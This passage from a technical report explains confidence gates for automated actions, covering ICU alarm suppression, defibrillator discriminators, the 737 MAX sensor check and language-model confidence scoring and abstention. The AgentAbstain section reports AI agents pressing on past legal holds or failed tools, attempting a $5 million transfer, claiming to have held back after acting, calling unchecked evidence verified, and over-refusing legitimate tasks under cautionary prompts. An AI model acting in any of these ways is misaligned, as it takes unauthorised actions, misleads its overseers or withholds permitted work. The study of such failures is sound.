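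Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm in five intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. The 461 patients' monitors produced 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Four nurse scientists judged whether 12,671 alarms for six types of abnormal rhythm were true. They found 11,251 false (about 89%), 1,405 true and 15 impossible to decide.

Poor signal quality can explain only a small share of the false alarms, since 9.3% of them had it, compared with 0.9% of the true alarms. A gate that silenced every alarm with a poor signal would have removed about 1,050 false alarms and about 13 true ones, but 88% of the remaining alarms would still have been false.

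Most of the false alarms came from readable signals that the monitor misclassified. One patient, whose heartbeat looked faint in six of the seven leads, accounted for 45% of all labeled alarms. The monitor repeatedly signaled a pause or asystole (a stopped heart), although the seventh lead clearly showed a heartbeat. Across all patients, at least one lead showed a heartbeat in 91% of the false asystole alarms.

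Drew and colleagues therefore recommend that monitors use every lead. A rule that silences an asystole alarm whenever any lead shows a beat would remove most of these false alarms, but it would also let noise in a single lead hide a real cardiac arrest, so the rule would have to check the signal quality of the lead showing the beat.

*Robust parameter extraction for decision support using multimodal intensive care data* (Clifford, Long and colleagues, 2008) describes the same kind of check using a different signal, arterial blood pressure. When the ECG monitor raises an alarm, the program examines 20 seconds of the pressure wave. If the wave looks clean and normal, and the pulse rate contradicts the alarm, the program suppresses the alarm. If the wave looks poor, the alarm sounds, because the pressure signal isn't reliable enough to overrule it.

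The researchers tuned the program on some of 5,386 labeled alarms from 447 patients and tested it on the rest. The share of true ventricular tachycardia alarms lost comes from *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* (Au-Yeung, Sahani and colleagues, 2019), since the original report did not give it.

| Type of alarm | Share false before the check | False alarms suppressed | True alarms lost |
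|---|---|---|---|
| Asystole | 90.7% | 93.5% | 0% |
| Extreme bradycardia (very slow heartbeat) | 29.3% | 81.0% | 0% |
| Extreme tachycardia (very fast heartbeat) | 23.1% | 63.7% | 0% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 46.6% | 33.0% | 9.4% |
| Ventricular fibrillation (uncoordinated quivering) | 79.6% | 58.2% | 0% |

Overall, the check suppressed 59.7% of false alarms. It did best on asystole, since a heart that has stopped cannot produce a normal pulse. It did worst on ventricular tachycardia, because the pressure wave can look normal even when the alarm is correct. The data set had 1,900 ventricular tachycardia alarms, of which about 1,015 were true, so suppressing 9.4% of the true alarms would mean missing about 95. A designer could keep most of the benefit by using the pressure check only for the other four alarm types.

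Confirmation also requires the second source to be available. Clifford and colleagues estimate that only about two-thirds of intensive-care patients have a pressure line in an artery. In the San Francisco study, the pressure signal was available for 28% of the labeled alarms, and the signal from the oxygen sensor, usually a clip on the finger, for 96%.

A gate can also blend its sources instead of letting one block the other. Clifford and colleagues describe a method for combining two heart-rate readings, x₁ and x₂:

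x = (η₂² x₁ + η₁² x₂) / (η₁² + η₂²)

Here η₁ and η₂ are the differences between each reading and the expected rate. If the expected rate is 80, the ECG gives 180 and the pressure wave gives 82, then η₁ is 100, η₂ is 2, and the blended rate is 82.04, so the ECG reading has almost no effect on the result.

The formula favors whichever source reports the least change, which is right if the patient is only brushing their teeth but badly wrong if the heart really is racing. Because the surprising reading is sometimes the accurate one, Clifford and colleagues added a correction that reduces the weight of a source with a poor signal, even when its reading is ordinary.

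### The PhysioNet challenge

*Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU* (Clifford, Silva and colleagues, 2015) sets out the rules of a public contest to suppress false heart alarms, which the research archive PhysioNet ran in 2015. The organizers collected 1,250 alarms of the same five types from four hospitals and three makes of monitor. Teams developed their programs on 750 of them, and the organizers kept the other 500 hidden for scoring. Each recording had two ECG leads and at least one pulse signal, from an artery or the oxygen sensor. In one event, the programs received only data from before the alarm, and in the other they also received the 30 seconds after it.

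The scoring formula penalized a lost true alarm five times as heavily as a false alarm that got through:

score = 100 × (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + 5 × FN)

TP is the number of true alarms kept, TN the number of false alarms suppressed, FP the number of false alarms kept and FN the number of true alarms lost. The hidden set had 157 true alarms and 343 false ones. A program that suppressed no alarms would score only 31.4, and one that suppressed all of them would score only 30.4.

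In *False alarm reduction in critical care*, Clifford, Kella and colleagues (2016) report that 38 teams took part. The winner of the real-time event scored 81.39 by suppressing 88% of false alarms and 8% of true ones (about 13 of 157). With 30 more seconds of data, the best program suppressed 80% of false alarms and only 1% of true ones.

These two results come from different teams, so comparing them directly, as is often done, doesn't isolate the benefit of waiting. The program that lost 1% with the extra data had lost 6% without it, and the real-time winner's loss fell from 8% to 5%. Some other programs did slightly worse with more data. The later event also used only half of the hidden recordings, so a difference of one or two percentage points is only one or two alarms. Waiting seems to help a well-designed program, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

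The organizers also combined the programs' outputs by majority vote, counting ties and missing votes in favor of sounding the alarm. A vote of all 38 final entries scored 60.15, well below the ten best programs. A vote of the 13 that had done best on the public recordings scored 84.26, more than any single entry. *False alarm reduction in critical care* attributes the poor result of the full vote to the many weak programs in it. The 84.26 is slightly inflated because the organizers tried every group size and reported the best result.

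Au-Yeung and colleagues later reached 83.08 with a single program, which kept 95% of true alarms and suppressed 85% of false ones. The program first scored 79.89. The team then changed its rule for slow heartbeats and reran it on the same hidden set, so the higher score does not come from a fully independent test.

All these programs worked on recordings, so the results do not show whether nurses respond faster or patients do better. Au-Yeung and colleagues see the remaining missed alarms as an obstacle to bedside use, since a single one could be fatal. The 69 papers that Chromik and colleagues reviewed, from searches up to December 2020, do not settle whether such programs improve nurses' responses or patients' outcomes. The reviewers expected many of the papers to be feasibility studies biased towards their authors' own methods, and they found no standard measure of alarm fatigue for comparing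 results.

### Defibrillators that check before a shock

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) monitors the heart and, without human review, delivers an electric shock when it detects a deadly rhythm. A needless shock can do serious harm. *When an Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator can Kill your Patient!* describes a 19-year-old in whom shocks triggered by electrical noise caused real ventricular fibrillation. But without a shock, a person in ventricular fibrillation will usually die within minutes.

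ICDs first check that a dangerous rhythm persists. A 2026 case report, *A Case of VF Misclassification Corrected by VF Therapy Assurance*, describes one patient's device, which needed 30 heartbeat intervals at a rate of at least 222 beats a minute, or about eight seconds, to detect the rhythm. To detect it again after a shock, the device needed only six intervals, or less than two seconds. The lower threshold makes sense because by then the patient has already gone some time without a proper pulse.

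Requiring a signal to persist does little to guard against a broken wire, because the wire can go on producing noise. In an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD), the wire from the device to the heart, called a lead, contains a conductor that senses the heartbeat near the lead's tip. *Performance of an ICD algorithm to detect lead noise* (Beau, Greer and colleagues, 2016) explains that when this conductor fails, the device may mistake the resulting noise for a very fast heartbeat.

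SecureSense, an algorithm from St. Jude Medical (now part of Abbott), compares two signals before an implanted defibrillator delivers a shock. The near-field signal comes from the sensing conductor, and the far-field signal covers a wider area of the heart. A real arrhythmia should appear in both. If the rapid beats appear only in the near-field signal, the device treats them as noise and withholds the shock.

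Lemmermöhle, Lackermair and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of lead detecting algorithms on inappropriate shocks*, studied 94 patients with failed leads at a hospital in Munich. An algorithm or remote monitoring detected the failure in 35 patients, and 3 of them (9%) received needless shocks, compared with 16 of the other 59 (27%). Those who were shocked received an average of 1 shock in the first group and 11 in the second.

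The true effect is probably smaller than reported. The researchers grouped patients by how doctors discovered the failure, and doctors often discover one because the patient received a needless shock, which puts that patient in the second group. The first group also combines noise algorithms such as SecureSense with systems that only send a warning, so the study doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from comparing two signals.

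Filtering a single signal can also work. Cardiovascular Business reports on a study of about 2,000 patients with defibrillators placed under the skin, some of which had a filter called SMART Pass. Over a year, 4.3% of patients with the filter received a needless shock, compared with 9.7% of those without it. After adjustment for age and device settings, the filter halved the number of patients affected.

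*Multicenter investigation of an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator algorithm* (2017) found that SecureSense correctly identified noise from damaged leads but was prone to miss interference from outside sources, such as surgical cautery and electromagnetic fields. SecureSense compares two signals recorded in the same body, so outside interference can reach both at once and make them agree.

The comparison can also fail in the more dangerous direction, by withholding a shock that the patient needs. Doctors have described five patients in whom SecureSense did this. *Recurrent implantable cardioverter-defibrillator shocks due to automatic deactivation* (Seiler, Schaarschmidt and colleagues) describes another case, in which the algorithm switched itself off and the patient received repeated needless shocks. Noise can block treatment even in a device without a second signal. *Failure of Ventricular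 Fibrillation Sensing During Subcutaneous Implantable Defibrillator Testing* (Saad, Ranganathan and Singh, 2024) describes a man whose diaphragm went into spasm during a test, and the electrical noise from the muscle stopped his defibrillator from delivering a shock. Case reports like these show that a failure can happen but don't measure how often it does.

Noise is a minor cause of needless shocks. In the ALTITUDE-NOISE study, noise and other sensing errors caused 8.5% of 1,570 such shocks. Poor signals accounted for a similar share of San Francisco's false alarms. Most needless shocks follow real but less dangerous fast rhythms that start in the heart's upper chambers. ICDs use other rules, called discriminators, to recognize these rhythms by their timing and shape.

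Specialists disagree somewhat about the risks of discriminators. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* states as a general rule that stricter settings raise the risk of withholding a needed shock. *Inappropriate ICD Shocks in Pediatric and Congenital Heart Disease Patients* cites evidence that discriminators reduced needless shocks without compromising needed treatment or raising mortality. Both can be true, because the evidence compares using discriminators with relying on heart rate alone, while the warning is about how strict to make them.

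Some devices add a sensor in the heart's upper chamber as a second source. This should help with rhythms that start there, but *Head-to-Head Comparison of Single- Versus Dual-Chamber ICD Discriminators for Tachyarrhythmia Detection* describes the existing evidence as limited and inconclusive.

A more independent check would measure blood flow, since a fibrillating heart pumps almost no blood, whatever the electrical signals look like. *Quantification of Electromechanical Coupling to Prevent Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Shocks* tested this in 50 patients, using a laser to measure flow in the tissue. But a program can mistake random noise for blood flow and withhold a vital shock. Of three ways to process the signal, only the one that looked for flow in time with the electrical heartbeat clearly separated a normal rhythm from fibrillation.

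### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could automatically push the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, seemed too high. A vane on each side of the nose measured this angle, but MCAS originally used only one of them on any given flight.

On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the left vane read about 21 degrees higher than the right. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In its final report, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) listed reliance on a single sensor among the contributing factors. It found that Boeing had considered this design acceptable because of incorrect assumptions about how pilots would respond to a malfunction.

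In March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed with 157 people on board. According to the Ethiopian authorities' preliminary report, the left vane's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after takeoff, while the right vane showed about 15. On both flights, comparing the two vanes would have exposed the fault.

The aircraft had software that was supposed to warn the pilots if the two vanes' readings differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, which combines an agreement rule with a persistence rule. But because of a software error, the warning worked only on planes with an optional display, which the Lion Air plane lacked. Even a working warning would not have stopped MCAS, because the comparison did not gate its commands.

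The US Federal Aviation Administration's airworthiness directive of November 2020 required new software that compares the two angle-of-attack vanes. If they differ by more than a threshold, which Boeing had earlier given as 5.5 degrees with the flaps retracted, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and leaves control with the pilots. The software also limits MCAS to one activation each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and the pilots can always overcome its push by pulling back on the control column. These limits matter if both vanes are wrong in the same way, which the comparison cannot detect.

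Requiring the two vanes to agree means that one bad vane is enough to disable MCAS. That is acceptable if the plane flies safely without it, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concluded from its own flight tests that the plane remains stable with MCAS off. Determining which vane is right when the two disagree would take a third source. Boeing also agreed, at EASA's insistence, to make the aircraft's systems more resilient to failures of these sensors.

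## Where the confidence score comes from and whether it can be trusted

A model can reach a wrong conclusion even from sound, confirmed inputs, so a confidence gate also tests the output. Its score can come from the model's output probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, the model's stated confidence, or a separate model trained to predict errors or harm. Most research on these scores uses language models and questions with known answers, because researchers can grade the answers quickly, so an emergency system would need its own tests.

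### Four sources of a score

A language model writes text in small units called tokens. At each step it calculates a raw score for every possible next token, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If the model answers a multiple-choice question with "2" and that token had a probability of 0.92, then 0.92 can serve as the confidence score. This takes almost no extra computation, since the model calculates the probability anyway, but many companies don't reveal it for their commercial models. Longer answers are harder to score because the probability of a correct answer can be split among many wordings.

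Raw probabilities are often too high. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, corrected them with temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant before the softmax step. They chose the constant using 1,000 questions with known answers and ran their experiments on another 1,000. For GPT-4o, the best constant was 4.1. If two options have raw scores 4.1 apart, this lowers the higher-scoring option's probability from 98% to 73%.

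To measure agreement, the system asks the same question several times and takes the share of answers that match the most common one. Seven matching answers out of eight give a score of 0.875. This works without access to the model's internals, but eight answers require eight full runs, and a reasoning model writes out a long chain of reasoning in each. Agreement misleads when the model repeats the same mistake, much as one communications fault misled three ShakeAlert stations. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 100 trivia questions and then collected three more answers to each. One model got nine questions wrong, and for four of them all three extra answers supported the mistake. The other got eight wrong, and the same happened for two.

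The system can also ask the model for a confidence score from 0 to 100, which adds only a few words to a single run. The score depends on how the prompt asks for it. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request without changing its meaning or the answer being scored, 4% to 9% of decisions at a threshold of 0.8 flipped. The effect can be much larger in small models. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters and found that slightly different prompts produced scores that barely correlated.

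Finally, engineers can train a separate model on past outputs that people have labeled right or wrong, or harmful or harmless. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, for instance, checks for harm. Another type, called a probe, is a simple formula applied to the main model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally while processing a question. A probe takes little compute to run but requires access to those activations. Both types need labeled examples, which are scarce for rare emergencies, and both may fail on cases unlike the ones they were trained on.

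### Calibration and ranking

A score is calibrated if outputs with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time, and likewise for every other value. It ranks well if right outputs tend to score higher than wrong ones. A score can do either without the other. Suppose a model proposes ten outputs, six right and four wrong:

| Outputs | Scores |
|---|---|
| Right | 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 |
| Wrong | 0.96, 0.94, 0.92, 0.85 |

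The usual measure of ranking is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right output scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table contains 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one right and one wrong output, and the right output scores higher in 23, so AUROC is 23/24 ≈ 0.96.

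The ranking is excellent, but the scores average 0.95 while only 60% of the outputs are right. A gate with a threshold of 0.9 releases nine outputs, three of them wrong. If the scores were accurate probabilities, the expected number of errors would be less than one. A threshold of 0.965 would release five outputs, all of them right, and block one right output. But finding that threshold requires past cases with known outcomes.

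The Brier score measures how far the scores are from what happened:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the confidence score, and y is 1 if the output was right and 0 if it was wrong. A lower Brier score is better, and the ten outputs above have a Brier score of 0.34. If the model had given every output a confidence score of 0.6, the Brier score would improve to 0.24 and calibration would be perfect. But AUROC would fall to 0.5, and the gate could only release all the outputs or none of them.

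Many studies also report the expected calibration error. Researchers group outputs with similar scores, measure the gap between each group's average score and the share of its outputs that were right, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg show that a low calibration error can mislead. Their small models' stated confidence looked well calibrated because it clustered near the models' average accuracy, but it did a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones. Agreement among samples had a worse calibration error but was about twice as good at separating them.

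Training can also make confidence scores look more reliable without making them better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that three small reasoning models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, and that confidence in wrong answers also clustered at high values. Rewarding one of the models for better calibration lowered its calibration error but did not raise its AUROC. The model rarely produced low scores during training, so it had little chance to learn when they were appropriate. Training it first on examples with confidence scores spread across the whole range improved both measures.

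Poor ranking is a worse fault in a gate than scores that are uniformly too high. Engineers can correct uniformly high scores if they have enough past cases, but no such correction can separate a right output from a wrong one with the same score.

### Comparing the sources

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared stated confidence with agreement in three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. They also tried a plain average of the two. The table gives the average AUROC:

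| Score | Runs | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, averaged | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Two runs with the combined score did better on average than eight runs with either score alone. Even so, an AUROC of 0.842 means that when a right answer is paired with a wrong one, the wrong one scores higher about one time in six.

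Stated confidence did even better on the trivia questions that Meyer and colleagues used, with an AUROC of 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for the other, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement. But each model made fewer than ten errors, so those figures are imprecise.

Evidence on probes is mixed. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites AUROC values of 0.6 to 0.8 for probes in small models whose stated confidence was near chance. In the larger Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues got only 0.59 from a probe and 0.62 from the output probabilities, though output probabilities reached 0.90 for GPT-4o on the same kind of question. A score that works for one model may therefore be nearly useless for another. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) cites surveys that found no single measure reliable across all tasks and types of error.

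### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested the stated confidence of 15 commercial models. Each model answered 200 private multiple-choice questions three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each answer. One human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and a minute per question.

The last column in this selection is calculated from the published accuracies. It gives the Brier score each participant would have received by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. A participant could do this without knowing which of its answers were right.

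| Participant | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score from a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly as accurate as the volunteer, but its Brier score was twice as high and no better than if it had given the same probability for every answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a newer model, scored much worse than a constant probability would have. It mostly gave probabilities near 25% or between 80% and 100%. Newer models are therefore not automatically safer behind a confidence gate, although larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation.

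ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasize a different comparison. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. That is a demanding standard, because the guesser earns a low score by being wrong most of the time and expecting to be.

Fifty of the questions were unknowable, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Even Flash-Lite was slightly underconfident on these. Its overconfidence came mainly from spatial puzzles and questions about exact words in well-known books. Models seem to report low confidence on obviously unanswerable questions, so the greater risk comes from questions that only look answerable.

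### Overconfidence on hard problems

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, but the gap depended on difficulty. The models were underconfident on easy science and reading questions and overconfident on logic puzzles. In one task, they predicted a person's age at death from sex and current age. When a guess had to be within a year of the true age, the models stated 34.2% confidence, but their guesses had only a 9.6% chance of being right, according to official life tables.

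Confidence falls more slowly than accuracy as problems get harder. If engineers tune a gate for severe outputs on mostly easy cases, it will therefore let through more errors on hard cases than its average error rate suggests.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example from research mathematics. The team had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis, each of which it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. The model then gave a probability for each and spent up to three weeks on them. The team excluded 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or the statement was flawed. The model settled nine of the other 87, with proofs in the proof-checking language Lean.

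| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model's stated chance of success averaged 61.7%, but it solved only 10.3% of the problems. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by stating 50% every time. The stated chances still helped to pick out promising problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 23.5% of the 17 problems with a stated chance of 75% or more, compared with 7.1% of the rest. A gate with a threshold of 0.9 would have released only one problem, which the model failed to solve.

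The AUROC is based on only nine successes, and several of those used the same argument. The task was also to predict a future success, which may be harder than judging a finished answer. The way the model chose the problems probably made the overconfidence look worse, because a selection of only high-scoring items will include many whose scores are too high by mistake. A confidence gate selects outputs in the same way, so engineers should measure errors among the outputs it releases, not across all outputs.

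### Tasks with many steps

An AI agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and accurate confidence scores for each step aren't enough to tell how likely the whole task is to succeed. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each with a perfectly calibrated confidence of 90%. If errors are independent, the whole task succeeds 0.9^10 ≈ 35% of the time. If all the errors happen in the same runs, it succeeds 90% of the time, and if every error happens in a different run, it never succeeds.

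In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) checked four models at several points during tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a simple baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all the checkpoints also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the tasks. Overconfidence is worse at that stage because an agent often looks things up first and takes irreversible actions at the end.

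### Do models act on their own confidence?

An outside gate might be unnecessary if a model withheld its output whenever its confidence was low. Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether models do this.

Kumaran and colleagues found that language models use their confidence to decide whether to abstain. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then went through them again with the option to abstain. It abstained on 56.6%, and its confidence in the first round predicted these choices far better than the difficulty of the question did. To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers added a pattern typical of high-confidence or low-confidence answers to Gemma 3 27B's activations while the model was running. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions at the strongest low-confidence setting and 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting.

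In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), models hardly responded when errors became more expensive. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost λ points, with λ between 0.1 and 100. If c is the chance of being right, answering is worthwhile when:

c − (1 − c)λ ≥ 0, or c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

A model should therefore answer only if it is at least 50% sure when λ is 1, 91% sure when λ is 10, and 99% sure when λ is 100. The models still answered almost everything. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

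The results are compatible because the experiments required different things of the model. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model abstains more on questions where its confidence is lower. Later in their study, they also varied the required confidence, but stated it directly in the prompt, for example as 80%. Wang and colleagues stated only the penalty, so the model had to work out the required confidence and then apply it. A model's confidence can influence its choices even if the model doesn't adjust those choices to the stakes.

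The choice of prompts and models may also explain part of the difference. Gemma rarely abstained under the first prompt that stated a required confidence, so Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 rewordings and used the most effective one. They also left out a Llama model that abstained only 4% of the time.

Even in the more favorable study, the model used its confidence inefficiently. Abstaining on more than half of the questions raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the rest only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Its output probabilities distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, withholding the same number of answers, lowest scores first, would have raised accuracy to about 94%. The real figure would depend on the shape of the curves, but the gap is large enough to favor a rule outside the model for deciding which answers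 to withhold.

Wang and colleagues tested such a rule by applying the formula above to each model's stated confidence, instead of letting the model decide whether to answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, this improved the results of all ten models when λ was 10 or more. GPT-5-mini's average result, scaled so that −1 means a wrong answer every time, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But the rule could not correct for overconfidence in the stated scores, and all ten models still ended below zero, the score for abstaining on every question.

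A gate can work better on easier material. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) had 11 models list the information needed to answer a question and rate their support for each item. The system answered only if the average rating was at least 0.90. It answered 87.6% of 817 questions about common misconceptions, and wrong answers fell from 13.1% of all questions to 8.9%. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have lowered that share only to about 11.5%, so the ratings did help identify wrong answers.

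The gate required three model calls per question instead of one. Of about 100 questions withheld per model, the model would have answered roughly 69 correctly, a false-block rate of around 10%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 lowered coverage by less than one percentage point, which suggests most ratings were bunched near the top.

### Can restraint replace a gate?

AgentAbstain, the benchmark of paired tasks by Liu and colleagues, tests restraint in agents that can change things. In three of its eight categories, the reason to stop appears only after work has begun: a necessary tool fails, two sources conflict, or a record contains a warning such as a legal hold. Across 1,637 such runs with 17 models, the agents did the following:

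| What happened | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent stopped | 62.6% |
| The reason appeared, but the agent went on | 27.6% |
| The agent never came across the reason | 8.6% |
| The agent acted before the reason could appear | 1.2% |

The agent had therefore already received the reason to stop in about three-quarters of the failures. Liu and colleagues call this mostly a failure to comply rather than a lack of awareness. That may go too far, because "appeared" means only that a tool returned the information, and an agent can overlook something in its input. The distinction matters less for a gate, because a rule outside the model could have blocked many of these runs by checking whether a required tool had returned an error or a record carried a hold.

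The best agent, Claude Opus 4.7, stopped in 79.4% of these runs, and the worst, DeepSeek V3.2, in 44.3%. Across the whole benchmark, agents were no more careful when a task would change something than when it only required a report. Three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, and it failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. The balance check was a crude gate that nobody had designed for this purpose.

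Restraint also varied from run to run. When the models attempted the tasks three times, the result changed on 16% of those where GPT-5.5 should have abstained and 37% of those where Kimi K2.5 should have. In 2.6% of runs where abstaining was right, the agent carried out the action and then reported that it had held back, which would mislead a supervisor who relied on the final message.

Stronger instructions to be cautious helped some models and hurt another. Liu and colleagues added a paragraph telling agents to check for ambiguity, contradictions and missing tools, and to refuse or ask if any check failed. The share of pairs that Gemini 3 Flash got right on both sides rose from 40.1% to 62.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 was already cautious, and its share fell from 59.1% to 51.2%. It abstained correctly more often, but its success on tasks where it should have acted dropped from 76.1% to 56.4%. Such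 instructions can be combined with a gate, but they may make some models refuse too often.

### Confident errors from bad inputs

A confidence score usually reflects how well an output fits the input, so it can stay high when the input is false, as with the undated stale prices in *SARC-DQ*.

Agents can also miss a visible fault. In one AgentAbstain task, a location log placed a person at two points about 7 km apart within ten minutes, and none of the models examined questioned it. Liu and colleagues treat this as physically implausible for someone on foot, but the implied speed of about 42 km/h is ordinary for driving, and some models suggested that the person was traveling, which weakens the example. Gemini 3 Flash's response is harder to defend because it called a verification tool that checked only the times, not the places, and then reported the evidence as verified.

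Suppose a model's score of 0.95 is accurate when its data are sound, but 10% of its inputs are corrupted in a way it cannot detect, and it is right only 40% of the time on those. Its true accuracy at that score is:

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.895

The error rate has risen from 5% to 10.5%, and more than half of the errors come from the corrupted tenth of the inputs. Raising the threshold to 0.96 would not selectively remove these inputs, because they score as high as the rest. If a data-quality gate removed four-fifths of them first, accuracy at the same score would recover to about 94%.

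## Setting the threshold by cost and by statistical guarantee

Once a gate has a usable confidence score, its designers must decide how high the score has to be. They can base the threshold on how serious each kind of error is, or they can choose an acceptable error rate and use past cases to find a threshold that meets it.

### Chow's rule

*On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for a pattern-recognition system with a reject option, meaning that it may decline to decide. The rule picks whichever choice has the lowest expected cost.

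Take a system that can shut down a chemical plant. A false shutdown costs 100, a missed emergency 500 and a human review 5, in any unit, and the reviewer always decides correctly and in time. If p is the probability that the emergency is real, the expected costs are:

- shut down: 100 × (1 − p)
- stay silent: 500 × p
- ask a human: 5

Shutting down has a lower expected loss than asking when 100 × (1 − p) < 5, that is, when p > 0.95. Staying silent has a lower expected loss than asking when 500 × p < 5, that is, when p < 0.01. The system should ask when p is between 0.01 and 0.95.

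If no human can answer in time, the system should shut the plant down when 100 × (1 − p) < 500 × p, which gives a single threshold:

p > 100 / (100 + 500) ≈ 0.17

The threshold at the same plant is therefore 95% when a reviewer is on duty and 17% when nobody is. A gate that kept the 95% threshold with nobody on duty would not act on an emergency that was 80% likely. The expected cost of not acting would be 400, compared with 20 for a shutdown.

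The arithmetic supports demanding more confidence for more severe outputs only where wrong action is the costlier error. If wrongly deleting a database costs 500 and wrongly keeping it costs 100, the threshold without review rises to 500/600, or 0.83. For the plant, missing the emergency is worse, so the threshold should be low even though a shutdown is drastic. Doubling both error costs leaves that threshold at 0.17. With a reviewer available, doubling them widens the range for referral to between 0.005 and 0.975, so higher stakes on both sides justify more review.

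Review may also cost more when the emergency is real, because the danger continues during the review. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives formulas that account for this. If review costs 5 in a false emergency but 50 in a real one, the threshold for shutting down falls from 0.95 to 0.66, while the threshold for staying silent barely changes.

Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities, which many models do not provide. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that errors in the probabilities make the rule suboptimal, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of output. Accuracy matters most near the thresholds because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the rule depends only on which side of a threshold the probability falls. Probabilities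 of 0.96 and 0.99, for example, lead to the same shutdown. But accuracy near a threshold of 0.01 is hard to check, because several hundred cases near it would contain only a handful of real emergencies.

Costs can be just as hard to determine, because a reviewer's time and a patient's injury have no common unit. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives this difficulty as a reason to fix a limit on risk or a minimum coverage instead.

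### Risk against coverage

The ten outputs used earlier to explain ranking also show how risk depends on coverage. Six were right and four were wrong. Lowering the confidence threshold releases them one at a time, starting with the highest scores:

| Outputs released | Coverage | Wrong outputs released | Error rate among released outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 6 | 60% | 1 | 16.7% |
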